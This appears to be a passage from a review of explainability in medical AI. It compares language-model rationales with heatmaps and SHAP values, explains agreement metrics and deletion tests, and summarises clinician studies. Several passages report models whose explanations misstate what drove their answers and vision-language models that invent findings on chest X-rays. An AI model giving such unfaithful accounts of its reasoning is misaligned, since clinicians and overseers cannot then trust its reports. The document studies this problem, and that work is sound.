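- The software resizes a slice of the atlas to fit the scan but does not align it with the patient's anatomy. A large tumour can push brain structures out of their usual places, and the atlas would then give the wrong names.
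- The code discards highlighted pixels that have no atlas label. If the classifier had relied on a mark at the edge of the scan, the heatmap might show it but the report could not.

The sample report then adds its own error by treating the highlighted area as the tumour, when the heatmap was supposed to show what influenced the classifier. About 64% of the labelled pixels fell in the front part of the cingulate gyrus, a fold deep between the brain's two halves. The language model wrote of "significant tumor involvement" there and warned of impulsivity and apathy as possible symptoms.

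The highlighted areas matched the tumours poorly, with an average Dice score of 0.384. The Dice score is twice the shared area divided by the sum of the two areas, so if the highlighted area and the tumour are the same size, about 62% of the highlighted area lies outside the tumour. Even this score is optimistic, because the researchers chose the cut-off for each scan using the true tumour outline, which a hospital wouldn't have for a new patient. They evaluated the reports only for vocabulary, readability and coherence.

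Another option is to show the heatmap to a vision-language model. *KANEx* (Shailya, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) gives LLaVA a chest X-ray with the heatmap drawn on it, along with the classifier's diagnosis. The prompt asks for abnormalities that support the diagnosis, or a statement that the findings are subtle. It doesn't offer the option of saying there are none, so the model will tend to justify a wrong diagnosis.

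Even with the researchers' improved heatmap method, the area shared by the heatmaps in that study and the bounding boxes around the findings was only about 6% to 8% of their combined area. The highlights therefore often directed LLaVA to the wrong place medically, although the low overlap is little evidence about their faithfulness. The researchers scored the text by comparing it with clinical reports, and that comparison can't show whether the text described the highlighted area.

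Lor and Lim, in *Integrating Visual XAI and LLMs for Interpretable Medical Image Analysis*, passed X-rays and heatmaps to language models as grids of numbers, shrunk to 64 by 64 or 28 by 28 values to fit into the prompt. On a standard 35-by-43 cm film, a nodule 2 cm across would cover less than two cells of the smaller grid. The language models wrote textbook descriptions of each disease when given no heatmap and referred to specific regions when given one. However, the researchers measured only readability and informativeness, so there is no evidence that the references were right.

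*XMorph* (2026) avoids part of this problem by giving the language model a ranked list of named image features with their SHAP values. The model no longer has to infer what a red patch means, although it can still misinterpret a feature.

Language models also add errors unrelated to the map. *HalluCXR* (Wang and Li, 2026) tested six vision-language models on 856 chest X-rays and found invented or incorrect content in 61.9% to 82.3% of their outputs. The most severe errors occurred on normal X-rays. A model that tends to describe disease on a normal X-ray could easily do the same when a heatmap appears to mark where to look.

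### Training a model to reason from a region

Le-Duc, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *S-Chain*, linked the text to image regions in the training data. Three doctors annotated about 12,000 brain MRI slices from 64 people, with and without dementia. For each slice, they drew boxes around the relevant regions, described what they saw, graded any shrinkage on standard scales, and gave the diagnosis. The researchers then trained vision-language models to write these four things in the same order, with the boxes written as coordinates.

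Learning all four steps improved the diagnoses. The accuracy of one model, ExGra-Med, rose from 49.4% when it learned only the diagnoses to 60.4% when it learned all four steps. However, its boxes overlapped with the doctors' boxes by only 25.3% on average.

To find out how much each step contributed, the researchers replaced the model's own steps with the doctors' correct ones:

| Correct steps supplied to the model | Accuracy |
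|---|---|
| None | 60.4% |
| Box | about 62% |
| Box and description | 99% |

Correct boxes made little difference, but adding correct descriptions raised performance to 99%. The diagnosis therefore depends strongly on the description, which itself depends little on the box coordinates. A phrase such as "no atrophy" may nearly reveal the diagnosis, which would explain part of the increase.

The model's accuracy reached 73% when the correct region was highlighted on the image instead of written as coordinates. The model seems to use a highlighted region better than one it has to locate from numbers, so printing coordinates beside a sentence is a weak way to link the sentence to its region.

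In another experiment, accuracy fell from 60.4% to 55.4% when each training image came with boxes from other images, and to 44.4% when there were no boxes. The wrong boxes preserved 11 of the 16 points that boxes added, so most of the benefit didn't require a box drawn for that particular image, although Le-Duc and colleagues conclude that accurate boxes are crucial. The wrong boxes may have helped because brain scans look alike, and a box from one patient often falls near the right structure in another.

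### Anchoring the words to the region

Le-Duc and colleagues also tried to strengthen the link inside the model. They averaged the vectors that represent the description's words to get c, and compared c with the similar vectors v, called tokens, that represent small parts of the image. They then added this penalty during training:

penalty = max(0, m + average similarity of c to tokens outside the box − average similarity of c to tokens inside the box)

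The margin m sets how much more similar the description must be to the inside of the box than to the outside. If m is 0.2 and the similarities are 0.5 inside and 0.4 outside, the penalty is 0.1. If the similarity inside rises to 0.6, the penalty disappears. A second new term pushed descriptions of different diagnoses apart.

Together, the two terms raised accuracy from 60.4% to 62.5%, or about 32 more correct images out of 1,542. The test images came from only nine people, so a gain of this size could easily come from one or two of them. Because the researchers added both terms at once, it is unclear whether the anchoring itself helped. The penalty makes the description's numbers resemble those of the region, but it does not require the diagnosis to depend on what the region shows.

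The box is an output, like the sentence after it, so researchers have to cover the region it marks to find out whether that region influenced the answer. Sadanandan and Behzadan did this in *Attention Without Grounding* (2026) with CheXagent, a vision-language model for chest X-rays, using boxes that radiologists had drawn. On one dataset, covering the radiologist's box weakened the model's answer much more than covering a random area of the same size. On another, there was no clear difference. A hospital could run the same test on the boxes that a model draws itself.

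They also covered 256 patches of each X-ray in turn to measure how each patch affected the answer, then compared these effects with heatmaps of the model's attention, the weight it gives each part of the image when it writes. In MedGemma-4B, patches with more attention were slightly less likely to affect the answer (correlation −0.098). A pipeline that turned those heatmaps into text would tend to name regions that had little effect on the answer.

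### Why built-in agreement proves little

If a language model writes the text from the map, the two should agree whether or not the map is right. How much a match says about the map depends on this ratio:

P(match if the map is faithful) / P(match if the map is unfaithful)

If a pipeline produces a match 95% of the time in both cases, the ratio is 1 and a match is not evidence of faithfulness. A mismatch still shows that the language model copied something incorrectly.

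Some papers use the word "faithful" for this kind of copying. *How good is my story* (2024) measures how faithful a narrative is to the explanation the language model received, and counts added general knowledge separately as "assumptions". In *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (2026), one language model writes a narrative and another extracts each feature's rank, direction and value. The system compares these with the SHAP values and sends any errors back for correction. If it finds no errors, it reports that the narrative is "100% faithful to the SHAP table". A clinician could easily take this to mean that the narrative is faithful to the risk model, but the system hasn't tested that.

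A narrative could pass that check and still mislead. In the earlier kidney example, a narrative saying that high urea raised the prediction would match the conditional SHAP values exactly, even though the model did not use urea.

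## Measuring agreement and finding the fault when the two disagree

Agreement between a rationale and an importance map is most informative when the model that wrote the rationale never received the map. Researchers then need a score for how well the two match, and a test to find which is wrong when they don't.

### Turning text and map into the same units

A written rationale can't be compared directly with a column of SHAP values. Someone first has to list the factors given as reasons in the rationale and match each one to a variable in the model. For an image, someone has to mark the region that a phrase describes, so that software can add up the heatmap values inside it.

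Matching factors to variables takes judgement. "Failing kidneys" could mean urea, creatinine, urine output or all three, and "septic shock" may match no variable. A model may also hold several versions of one measurement. In *Standalone LLM and a Pre-specified Agentic Pipeline for Explaining ICU Mortality Predictions*, one of the most influential variables was a patient's lowest oxygen saturation. If such a model also has the average saturation, "low oxygen" in the text could match one variable or both, and counting both will give higher agreement for the same sentence. A simple word search also wrongly counts "despite a normal temperature" as giving temperature as a reason.

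In their kidney-injury study, Dasula and colleagues avoided the problem by making the language model list its five most important variables in a fixed format. This removes the guesswork, but a clinician would normally read a paragraph, in which the model might give different reasons.

Phrases about images are harder to check. *RL-ACRGNet* (2026), a system that writes chest X-ray reports, divides its heatmap into upper, middle and lower zones on each side, so a reader can check "right lower" against one zone. But the zones don't match the lobes of the lung. The top of the lower lobe lies behind the middle of the lung, so pneumonia there appears in the middle zone, and an accurate heatmap would seem to contradict a text that correctly says "lower lobe". Code can also mix up the patient's left and right.

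Another option is a phrase-grounding model, which takes a sentence and draws a box on the image. *A Comparison of Object Detection and Phrase Grounding Models* (2025) tested one on chest X-rays. The sentences can be complicated. For example, one in the paper describes faint opacities at the bases of both lungs and gives two possible causes. A single box around both bases would also include much of the heart. The grounding model also makes mistakes, so an apparent conflict between the text and the heatmap may be due to an error in the box.

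### Three scores for one patient

Suppose a mortality model gives an invented patient a high risk, and the rationale says: "High risk of death because of raised lactate, urea and creatinine." These are her five largest SHAP values, on the log-odds scale:

| Variable | SHAP value | Does the text give it as a reason? |
|---|---|---|
| Lactate | +0.90 | Yes, as raising the risk |
| Age | +0.60 | No |
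| Oxygen saturation | +0.40 | No |
| Urea | −0.30 | Yes, as raising the risk |
| Breathing rate | +0.20 | No |

The commonest score is the overlap between the two lists, also called the Jaccard index:

overlap = factors on both lists / factors on either list

The text and the top three SHAP values share only lactate out of five distinct factors, so the overlap is 1/5, or 0.20. The same text shares lactate and urea with the top five, out of six distinct factors, so the overlap rises to 2/6, or 0.33. A text with three factors can't score above 3/5 against a list of five, so 0.33 is more than half the highest possible score.

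Coverage, on which *NEURON* averaged 0.942, is the share of total absolute importance that belongs to the variables the text mentions. Lactate and urea have absolute values of 0.90 and 0.30, out of 2.40 for all five variables, so the text covers 50%. A text can score 100% on coverage by listing every variable, but overlap penalises that padding.

Coverage of the top five also leaves out all lower-ranked features. In the credit-risk model from *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, the top five features held 67.4% of the total importance, and the top eight were needed to reach 80%. If the mortality model were similar, lactate and urea would account for only about a third of the total. Creatinine ranks below the top five, so any importance it has would add a little to that share.

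None of these scores uses the signs of the SHAP values. The rationale gives urea as a reason for the high risk, but urea's SHAP value is negative. The rationale therefore has the right direction for only one of the two shared factors, lactate. Counting only lactate lowers the coverage from 50% to 38%.

The text may still be medically correct. Suppose the patient's urea, measured as blood urea nitrogen, is 22 mg/dL. Many laboratories would call that slightly raised. But the intensive-care patients in the *Standalone LLM* study averaged 25 mg/dL, and compared with patients like those, a value of 22 could well lower her predicted risk. The text and the SHAP value would then disagree because the text uses healthy people as the reference and the SHAP value uses other intensive-care patients.

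The wording of the question can also create conflicts over direction. AlMarri, Marti and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers*, asked language models whether each feature of a loan application would have a positive, negative or neutral effect, and found that the models' explanations often did not match their SHAP values. But the question did not include the borrower's figures, and "annual income" could reasonably be called positive or negative, depending on the income.

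### How much heat falls inside the named region

For an image, the simplest score is the share of the heatmap's total heat that falls inside the region named in the text. It means little until someone compares it with the size of the region:

relative heat = share of heat inside the region / region's share of the image

Suppose the heat on a 7-by-7 grid adds up to 20 units. The text says "right lower lobe", which matches six cells, and those cells hold 9 units. So 45% of the heat falls in 12% of the image, a ratio of 3.7. If the text had said "changes in both lungs", the region might be 24 cells holding 12 units. It would hold more of the heat, 60%, but the ratio would be only 1.2 because the region covers about half the image.

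The phrase-grounding study uses a "containment ratio", the share of a predicted box that lies inside the area where radiologists' eyes rested while they examined the finding. Those areas are fairly large, so an imprecise box can still score well.

A ratio above 1 is also easy to reach, because a heatmap that favours the lungs over the corners of the film will exceed 1 for almost any region in the chest. Sadanandan and Behzadan used stricter controls, comparing the radiologist's box around a finding with the same box moved elsewhere and with random boxes. MedGemma-4B's attention scored 0.037 for coverage of the true box, lower than the 0.042 for the shifted box and the 0.052 and 0.048 for two kinds of random box. The same comparison would work for a region taken from a rationale.

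Even a text that always named the right place would often conflict with the heatmap. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026) measured how often the hottest point of a Grad-CAM heatmap fell inside radiologists' outlines of 520 findings. The point fell inside the outline for 57.5% of findings with a DenseNet-121 classifier and 38.1% with a vision transformer. When radiologists marked the most representative point themselves, the figure was 88.8%. On X-rays from two Vietnamese hospitals, the classifiers' figures were only 32.7% and 22.4%, respectively. A lobe is larger than an outline around the disease, so text about lobes would match somewhat more often, but a hospital can still expect many conflicts even when the text is correct.

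### Fourteen patients in intensive care

*Standalone LLM and a Pre-specified Agentic Pipeline for Explaining ICU Mortality Predictions* applied the overlap score to real patients from eICU, a database of intensive-care stays. An XGBoost model predicted death in hospital with an AUROC of 0.855. A small language model, Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters, then received each patient's data and the XGBoost model's risk estimate, but not the SHAP values. It explained the risk in two ways, with a single prompt and with a four-step pipeline that interpreted the data, applied clinical guidelines, weighed possible diagnoses and wrote the explanation.

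The researchers generated explanations for 38 patients. They had SHAP rankings for only some of these patients, and removed one single-prompt explanation because it revealed the patient's outcome. That left 14 patients for the comparison. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals.

| Measure | Single prompt | Four-step pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap with the top three SHAP values | 0.171 (0.075 to 0.279) | 0.077 (0.018 to 0.143) |
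| Guideline grounding | 0.143 (0.071 to 0.238) | 0.762 (0.571 to 0.929) |
| Direction fits the predicted risk | 92.9% | 78.6% |
| Plausibility | 0.671 | 0.700 |

The pipeline's explanations referred to clinical guidelines far more and overlapped less than half as much with the SHAP values. This makes sense because a guideline describes which patients are generally at risk, not how one XGBoost model computes its score. The direction score is cruder than the check above because it shows only whether the text fits a high or low prediction, which it did for 13 and 11 of the 14 patients.

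How good is an overlap of 0.171? That depends on what random guessing would score, and the study reports neither the number of variables in the model nor the number of factors in each explanation. Its table of patient characteristics has 17 rows. One of these, the length of the stay, is unknown when the model makes its prediction, but the text also mentions a coma score, so 17 variables is a reasonable guess. Suppose each explanation names three of them at random. The chance of matching exactly one of SHAP's top three is 40.1%, of matching two 6.2%, and of matching all three 0.1%. The expected overlap is:

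0.401 × 0.20 + 0.062 × 0.50 + 0.001 × 1 ≈ 0.11

Five random factors per explanation would give 0.14, and three random factors from 30 variables would give 0.06. The single prompt may therefore have done slightly better than guessing, but there is no sign that the pipeline did. Half of the single-prompt explanations shared at least one factor with SHAP's top three, but randomly chosen factors would do so for 46% of patients.

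The language model is only part of the reason for the low scores. After the researchers cleaned the data for the prompts, lactate was missing for 81.5% of test patients and mean arterial pressure for 84.7%. XGBoost may have used those gaps as evidence, which the language model is unlikely to infer. XGBoost also kept its original inputs while the language model received the cleaned ones, so their explanations were based on slightly different records. A larger language model would probably also do better than one with 3 billion parameters.

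Dasula and colleagues found a small average overlap of 0.145 in their kidney-injury data. This is still more than chance would produce, since the same kind of calculation gives about 0.06 for random picks.

*Prompt-Sensitive Decision Behavior of Large Language Models* (2026) tested a more capable model, GPT-5.3 Instant, on patients in intensive care with bleeding in the brain. The model ranked all 18 variables by importance, and the researchers compared its ranking with the average size of XGBoost's SHAP values across 435 patients. Across four prompts, the rank correlation ranged from 0.319 to 0.474, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Only the highest correlation was statistically significant, and only just (P = .049).

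One notable difference was in the motor part of the coma score, which records how well a patient can move in response to commands or pain. The language model consistently ranked it among the more important variables, while SHAP ranked it among the least important. Doctors would probably agree with the language model. But XGBoost also had the eye and verbal scores and the strength of each limb, which contain much of the same information. If it relied mainly on those, a low rank for the motor score would accurately describe the model without implying that movement is medically unimportant.

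### The map is not a fixed standard

All these scores treat one importance map as correct, though another method can give a different map for the same prediction. *A Comparative Explainability Framework for DeBERTa-v3 in Zero-Shot Medical Abstract Classification* (2026) compared the words that several methods ranked highest when a model sorted medical abstracts by topic. For one abstract about the nervous system, the overlap was 0.200 between SHAP and LIME and 0.352 between SHAP and occlusion. In the credit study, *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, SHAP and LIME shared eight of their top ten features but only one of their top three, and SHAP ranked LIME's top feature eleventh.

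A rationale with an overlap of 0.20 may therefore agree with SHAP about as well as LIME does. It would be sensible to score each rationale against at least two maps and to distrust any conclusion that depends on which map the researcher picked.

A language model can also agree closely with SHAP and still predict poorly. When Dasula and colleagues put XGBoost's top five SHAP values into the model's prompt, the overlap rose from 0.145 to 0.658, and the model gave the same direction as SHAP for 99.9% of the shared variables, up from 60%. Its accuracy rose only from 49% to 52%. They call this "shallow adoption" because the model copied XGBoost's reasons but hardly changed its own predictions. Four worked examples raised accuracy to 68.3%, but the overlap was only 0.204. A hospital that chose between the two prompts by overlap alone would have picked the one with SHAP values, even though its predictions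 were little better than guessing.

### Comparing what drove the answer with what drove the explanation

The matching problem disappears if researchers ignore what the explanation says and look at which inputs influenced it. Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, introduced a measure of this kind called CC-SHAP. It applies to a language model that explains its own answer:

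1. Compute a SHAP value for each word of the prompt, showing how much it contributed to the model's answer.
2. Do the same for every word of the model's explanation.
3. Divide each set of values by the sum of their sizes, so that long and short outputs are comparable, and average the results over the explanation.
4. Compare the two lists of shares, a for the answer and e for the explanation, by cosine similarity.

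CC-SHAP = Σⱼ aⱼeⱼ / ( √Σⱼ aⱼ² · √Σⱼ eⱼ² )

The result is 1 if the two lists are the same, about 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite. Here is an invented prompt with three important words:

| Word in the prompt | Share for the answer | Share for the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Lactate | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Age | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Urea | 0.1 | 0.7 |

The answer depended mostly on lactate and the explanation mostly on urea, and CC-SHAP is 0.44.

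Parcalabescu and Frank applied the measure to 11 language models and five non-medical tasks. Most scores were between −0.2 and 0.25, so answers and explanations had little in common. Each example took about four minutes to compute, which limited them to 100 examples per task.

In *Do Vision & Language Decoders use Images and Text equally?*, Parcalabescu and Frank (2024) extended CC-SHAP to models that also take images, testing small models from 2023 and 2024 on ordinary photographs. The text of the prompt made up at least 85% of the contributions to the models' answers. The image's share was 1 to 30 percentage points higher for the explanations than for the answers, and three of the four models often had negative CC-SHAP scores. A radiology model that behaved this way could answer mainly from the wording of the question and then describe the X-ray in detail to justify the answer.

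CC-SHAP doesn't check what the explanation claims, so it can also give a false one a high score. If a model wrote "I gave no weight to her age", the word "age" in the prompt would probably contribute a lot to that sentence. If age had also driven the answer, the score would be high even though the statement was false.

### Training models to agree with themselves

Admoni, Amir and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say*, replaced SHAP with LIME and a form of integrated gradients, which reduced the computation enough to make the comparison on a large scale. They collected more than 85,000 answers from two Llama models to multiple-choice questions on common sense and school science, with about five explanations for each answer.

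Admoni and colleagues also prefer rank correlation to cosine similarity. In the example above, the order of the words is lactate, age, urea in the answer and urea, lactate, age in the explanation. The rank correlation is −0.5, but the cosine similarity is 0.44, and it can't be negative when all the shares are positive. On one set of questions, the worst and best of five explanations averaged 0.05 and 0.32 by rank correlation, but 0.077 and 0.087 by cosine similarity. They take the wider spread as a sign that rank correlation separates good explanations from bad ones. The spread is weak evidence by itself, because random noise would also spread five scores apart.

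They then trained the models on pairs of explanations, teaching them to prefer the one that scored higher. For the larger model, the average score on those questions rose from 0.182 to 0.206, while accuracy fell from 70.3% to 69.7%. Training on only the high-scoring explanations, with no low-scoring ones for contrast, lowered the score to 0.107. The gains carried over to other sets of questions, so the models were learning more than noise.

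However, the gains did not carry over to other ways of computing the importance map. Models trained with LIME mostly improved only when scored with LIME, and the same was true of integrated gradients. The two methods ranked the same explanation first out of five about 20% of the time, and their top threes overlapped by about 60%. Random rankings would give the same two figures, although Admoni and colleagues call this moderate agreement. If the two methods don't rank the same explanation first more often than chance, a higher score from one of them is weak evidence of faithfulness.

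Agreement of this kind was also largely unrelated to accuracy, since right and wrong answers had about the same agreement scores. In a small check, three people rated the explanations 2.92 out of 3 for plausibility before training and 2.88 after it, so a reader would be unlikely to notice any change.

### Why this is self-consistency and not faithfulness

Parcalabescu and Frank themselves say that CC-SHAP doesn't measure faithfulness. They argue that a faithful explanation and the answer must depend on similar inputs, but that this isn't enough, because the model could process the same inputs in different ways. Suppose a model's answer and explanation both depend heavily on lactate. The model might base its answer on the presence of a lactate result, as a sign that doctors were worried enough to order the test, but write in its explanation that high lactate suggests shock. CC-SHAP would be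 high even though the explanation gives the wrong reason.

In *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) tested whether such measures can be used to tell faithful explanations from unfaithful ones. They edited the facts a model relies on to produce two versions that give the same answer for different reasons. For example, one version has Rihanna as a researcher and the other has her as a lawyer, so both answer no when asked whether she is a singer. An explanation that fits one version is unfaithful to the other, and a good measure should give the faithful explanation a higher score.

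For explanations written after the answer, CC-SHAP was right between 34.5% and 89.8% of the time across four tasks and two models, where guessing would be right half the time. It scored above 50% in five of the eight tests and did better than the other two measures, but six of its eight results were within seven points of guessing. The other two, the lowest and the highest, both came from a task in which the alterations often seem to have failed, so neither is strong evidence.

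Some researchers train a model's explanations on the effect an input has on its decision, instead of the input's score in an importance map. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) changes the prompt, checks whether the decision changes, and rewards the model for mentioning the change if and only if it affected the decision. *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025) instead builds its training explanations around the word that an attribution method ranks highest, and calls them "pseudo-faithful" for that reason. Training on measured effects seems sounder, since a mistake in the importance map can't become part of the target. Like the hint tests, though, this method covers only the changes that researchers think to make.

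### Hiding what each explanation points to

When the written rationale and the heatmap disagree about a patient, the clinician needs to know which to believe, and an agreement score doesn't show this. The most direct check is a small deletion test with only two candidates: hide what each one identifies as important and run the model again.

Suppose a model gives a chest X-ray a probability of 0.82 for pneumothorax, air that has leaked around the lung. The text says that the edge of the lung is visible near the top of the right side, with air beyond it. The heatmap highlights a chest drain, a tube that doctors insert to let such air out. The hospital's technical team covers each region, and then both:

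| What the model receives | Predicted probability |
|---|---|
| The original film | 0.82 |
| The lung edge hidden | 0.79 |
| The drain hidden | 0.31 |
| Both hidden | 0.29 |
| An unrelated patch of similar size hidden | 0.80 |

Hiding the lung edge lowers the prediction by 0.03, barely more than hiding an unrelated patch, while hiding the drain lowers it by 0.51. The heatmap was therefore right about what drove the prediction, and the text was wrong. *Did the Model Use That?* (2026) calls it an omission when a text leaves out something that influenced the answer, and a false attribution when it cites something that had almost no influence. This text makes both errors, by leaving out the drain and citing the lung edge.

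This verdict is only about the model. The patient may well have a pneumothorax, and the text may describe it correctly, which a radiologist can check on the film. But if a patient has a drain, doctors already know about the problem. A model that detects drains could look accurate in testing and still miss patients with an untreated pneumothorax, who need it most.

The test has four possible outcomes:

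| Hiding the text's region | Hiding the map's region | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Little change | Large fall | The map is right about the evidence and the text is wrong |
| Large fall | Little change | The text is right about the evidence and the map is wrong |
| Large fall | Large fall | The model needs both regions, and each explanation is incomplete |
| Little change | Little change | Either region is enough alone, or the model relied on something else |

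If a separate model writes the rationale, the team has to rerun the classifier that made the prediction, because rerunning the model that wrote the rationale would show only whether the rationale changes.

A hospital can't do this for every film, so it might save the test for cases where the two explanations conflict. Some evidence suggests that conflict is a useful warning. Dasula and colleagues trained a second model to predict whether their language model's answer was right, using the language model's disagreement with XGBoost's SHAP values and the confidence of both the language model and XGBoost. The second model was correct 77% of the time, compared with 68.3% for assuming that every answer was right. It's unclear how much of that gain came from the disagreement rather than from XGBoost's confidence.

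### When the evidence appears twice

The last row of that table is the hardest to interpret. For the earlier patient with pneumonia in both lungs, either side is enough for the prediction, so the text might mention the left side while the heatmap highlights the right. If hiding both sides lowers the prediction from about 0.80 to 0.30, the text and the map each identified only half of the evidence. If the prediction stays near 0.80, the model was using something that neither shows, such as a mark on the film or the wording of the question.

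The model may well be answering from the wording of the question. In the audit by Sadanandan and Behzadan, LLaVA-RAD gave the same answer without the X-ray 99.1% of the time. Its attention map still correlated positively (0.137) with the effect of hiding each part of the image, which was better than MedGemma's. But hiding parts of the image barely changed its answers, so there was almost no effect for the map to match.

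Duplicated evidence could also make the conclusion about the drain wrong. When the lung edge is hidden, the drain is still visible and may be enough to keep the prediction at 0.79, even if the model normally uses both. The team therefore also hides both regions together. Hiding the lung edge after the drain lowers the prediction only from 0.31 to 0.29, so the drain was not masking a large effect of the edge. If the prediction had dropped to 0.05 instead, the text would have been partly right. Averaging over the two orders of hiding the regions, as SHAP does, attributes about 0.51 of the total fall of 0.53 to the drain and about 0.03 to the lung edge.

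Patient records usually contain overlapping evidence. The rationale for the patient with high lactate also mentions creatinine, which is not among her top five SHAP values. Replacing only her creatinine with a typical value might not change the prediction, because her urea carries much of the same information. Replacing both shows whether her kidney function affected the prediction, but not which of the two tests the model used.

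### When the covered image looks unnatural

A prediction can also fall just because covering part of the film makes it look unnatural. The example covers an unrelated patch to check for this. If covering that patch had lowered the prediction to 0.40, the fall to 0.31 when the drain was covered would be weak evidence that the prediction depended on the drain.

Some ways of filling the gap are especially bad for a particular finding. Air looks black on an X-ray, so a black patch over the top of the lung could look like a larger pneumothorax and raise the prediction. A pale strip that follows the drain exactly would leave its shape on the film. A rectangle that extends beyond the drain avoids this but also hides some lung.

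The practical solution is to fill the covered area in several ways and accept a result only if it holds for all of them. Sadanandan and Behzadan did this with CheXagent. On the dataset where covering the radiologist's box mattered, covering it had a larger effect than covering a random area, by 0.568 with grey and 0.692 with blur. The difference should have been smaller with blur if the grey rectangle had been distorting the model's output, but it was larger.

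Real films can sometimes replace edited ones. Many patients with a drain have X-rays from just before and just after doctors inserted it. If the prediction jumps from 0.30 to 0.80 when the drain appears, although the radiologist sees the same amount of air or less, the drain is the likely cause. However, a single pair of films can't rule out that other changes in the patient caused the jump.

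## What clinicians prefer and how far they follow the advice

Clinicians at work usually have to judge a rationale and a heatmap by reading them, whereas a technical team can hide parts of an X-ray to test whether either one reflects the model. Some researchers have asked clinicians which explanations they prefer, and others have measured how far an explanation moves clinicians' decisions towards the AI's advice.

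### Hip fractures from an untrusted source

Gale, Carneiro and colleagues (2018) ran an early test of the pairing in *Producing radiologist-quality reports for interpretable artificial intelligence*. Their classifier detected hip fractures on pelvic X-rays about as well as a radiologist. They trained a text generator on the classifier's image features to write one short sentence per X-ray, giving the fracture's location, how far the bone had shifted, and whether it had splintered.

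Five doctors scored explanations for 30 fractures on a scale from 1 (completely unsatisfactory) to 10 (perfect). The researchers told them to imagine that each diagnosis came from an unknown and untrusted source.

| Explanation | Average score | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Heatmap | 4.4 | 2 to 6 |
| Sentence | 7.0 | 6 to 8 |
| Heatmap and sentence | 8.8 | 8 to 9 |

The ranges barely touch, so the order is fairly convincing even with only five doctors. But every film showed a real fracture, so the doctors had no false alarms to catch. The sentences were also unusually good. The radiologist who had written the training labels checked 200 of them and found that 98% described the fracture type properly, compared with 78% of the original reports, which often left it out. Doctors might have scored the pair lower if the sentences had been vague or wrong.

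The scores also don't measure faithfulness. Gale and colleagues accept that a description written after a decision may not reflect how the decision was made, but they argue that doctors want such descriptions anyway because they are used to getting them from other doctors.

### When adding a heatmap lowers the rating

Wagner and Schlippe (2026), in *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis*, got a different result with more participants and more kinds of explanation. They surveyed 33 people, of whom 15% were medical students and the rest physicians, mostly not radiologists. The participants rated AI diagnoses of chest X-rays with eight kinds of explanation and with none. These are the average ratings for applicability, meaning whether the explanation could be used in practice, on a scale from 1 to 5:

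| Visual | No text | Report | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.64 | 3.36 | 2.76 |
| Heatmap | 2.42 | 2.88 | 2.39 |
| Bounding box | 3.55 | 3.88 | 2.64 |

Adding a heatmap lowered the rating in every column, while adding a bounding box raised it except with the chatbot. Participants also thought a heatmap alone slowed them down compared with no explanation (2.06 against 2.64 for speed). With a report, the difference between the heatmap and the bounding box was statistically significant. Wagner and Schlippe give no significance test for the drop from 3.36 to 2.88, so some of it may be chance.

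Several differences from the hip-fracture study could explain the conflict. Half of the diagnoses here were wrong. The text was a full radiology report, which describes the whole film and doesn't necessarily give reasons for the diagnosis. In one published example, the AI's diagnosis is collapsed lung tissue, but the report describes a small pneumothorax and never mentions a collapse. The published examples also pair different explanations with different diagnoses, so participants may have reacted partly to the case.

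Clinicians who want to find the disease quickly have good reason to prefer boxes. But a hospital that replaced its heatmaps with boxes because of this preference would lose the visual that could show that a model relies on the word PORTABLE.

Explanations that participants rated highly also didn't stop them from accepting the AI's mistakes. Across all the methods, half of the participants trusted false AI diagnoses. With the top-rated pair, a box and a report, 32% of the participants' own diagnoses were false and another 20% were partly false.

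### Measuring how far a decision moves

People may prefer an explanation that makes them more likely to misread the AI, as Kayser and colleagues point out, so researchers also need to record what people do. One common measure is the weight of advice. A participant makes a first estimate I, sees the AI's advice A, and makes a final estimate F:

weight of advice = |F − I| / |A − I|

Suppose a surgeon plans to order 4 units of blood for an operation, the AI advises 2, and she settles on 3. She has moved one unit out of a possible two, so the weight of advice is 0.5. It would have been 0 if she had kept to 4 units and 1 if she had switched to 2.

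The formula is undefined when the first estimate already matches the advice. It also ignores the direction of the change, so the surgeon would still have scored 0.5 if she had reacted to the advice by ordering 5 units.

Panigutti, Beretta and colleagues (2022) used this measure in *Understanding the impact of explanations on advice-taking*, with 28 healthcare workers, including 20 nurses and 5 doctors. The participants estimated patients' chances of having a heart attack soon. For one patient they saw only the AI's suggestion, and for another they also saw an explanation that coloured the relevant conditions in the patient's history and summarised them in writing.

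The median weight of advice was 0 without the explanation and 0.31 with it. The AI's advice always counted as 100%, so a participant who started at 40% and gave the advice a weight of 0.31 would have moved 31% of the way toward it, finishing at about 59%.

Many participants were dissatisfied with the explanation, even though it had moved them towards the system's advice. One doctor said it made the decision "lengthy and arduous", and participants reported no more trust in the system with it than without it. The researchers showed only correct advice, so every move towards it was an improvement. They couldn't tell whether the explanation would have moved people just as far towards a wrong prediction.

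### Blood products before surgery

In *Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations*, Hur, Lee and colleagues (2025) at least partly separated the effect of the importance map from that of the text. They recruited 63 surgeons and physicians who had prescribed blood products before operations. Each participant made decisions about written patient cases before and after seeing the AI's result. The result came alone, with SHAP values, or with SHAP values and a clinical interpretation. Each version had six cases, and the researchers varied the order of the versions.

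The table shows the average weight of advice by seniority. Group sizes are not reported with these figures, but other averages in the study imply 11 faculty (the senior doctors), 9 fellows and 43 residents.

| Group | Result only | With SHAP | With SHAP and interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faculty | 0.34 | 0.57 | 0.73 |
| Fellows | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| Residents | 0.51 | 0.59 | 0.73 |

Faculty were the most sceptical of a result shown without an explanation, but with the full explanation they followed the advice as far as the residents did. This is welcome if the advice is good, but it also means the hospital's most experienced doctors are less likely to resist bad advice. The changes among fellows could be due to chance (P = .135).

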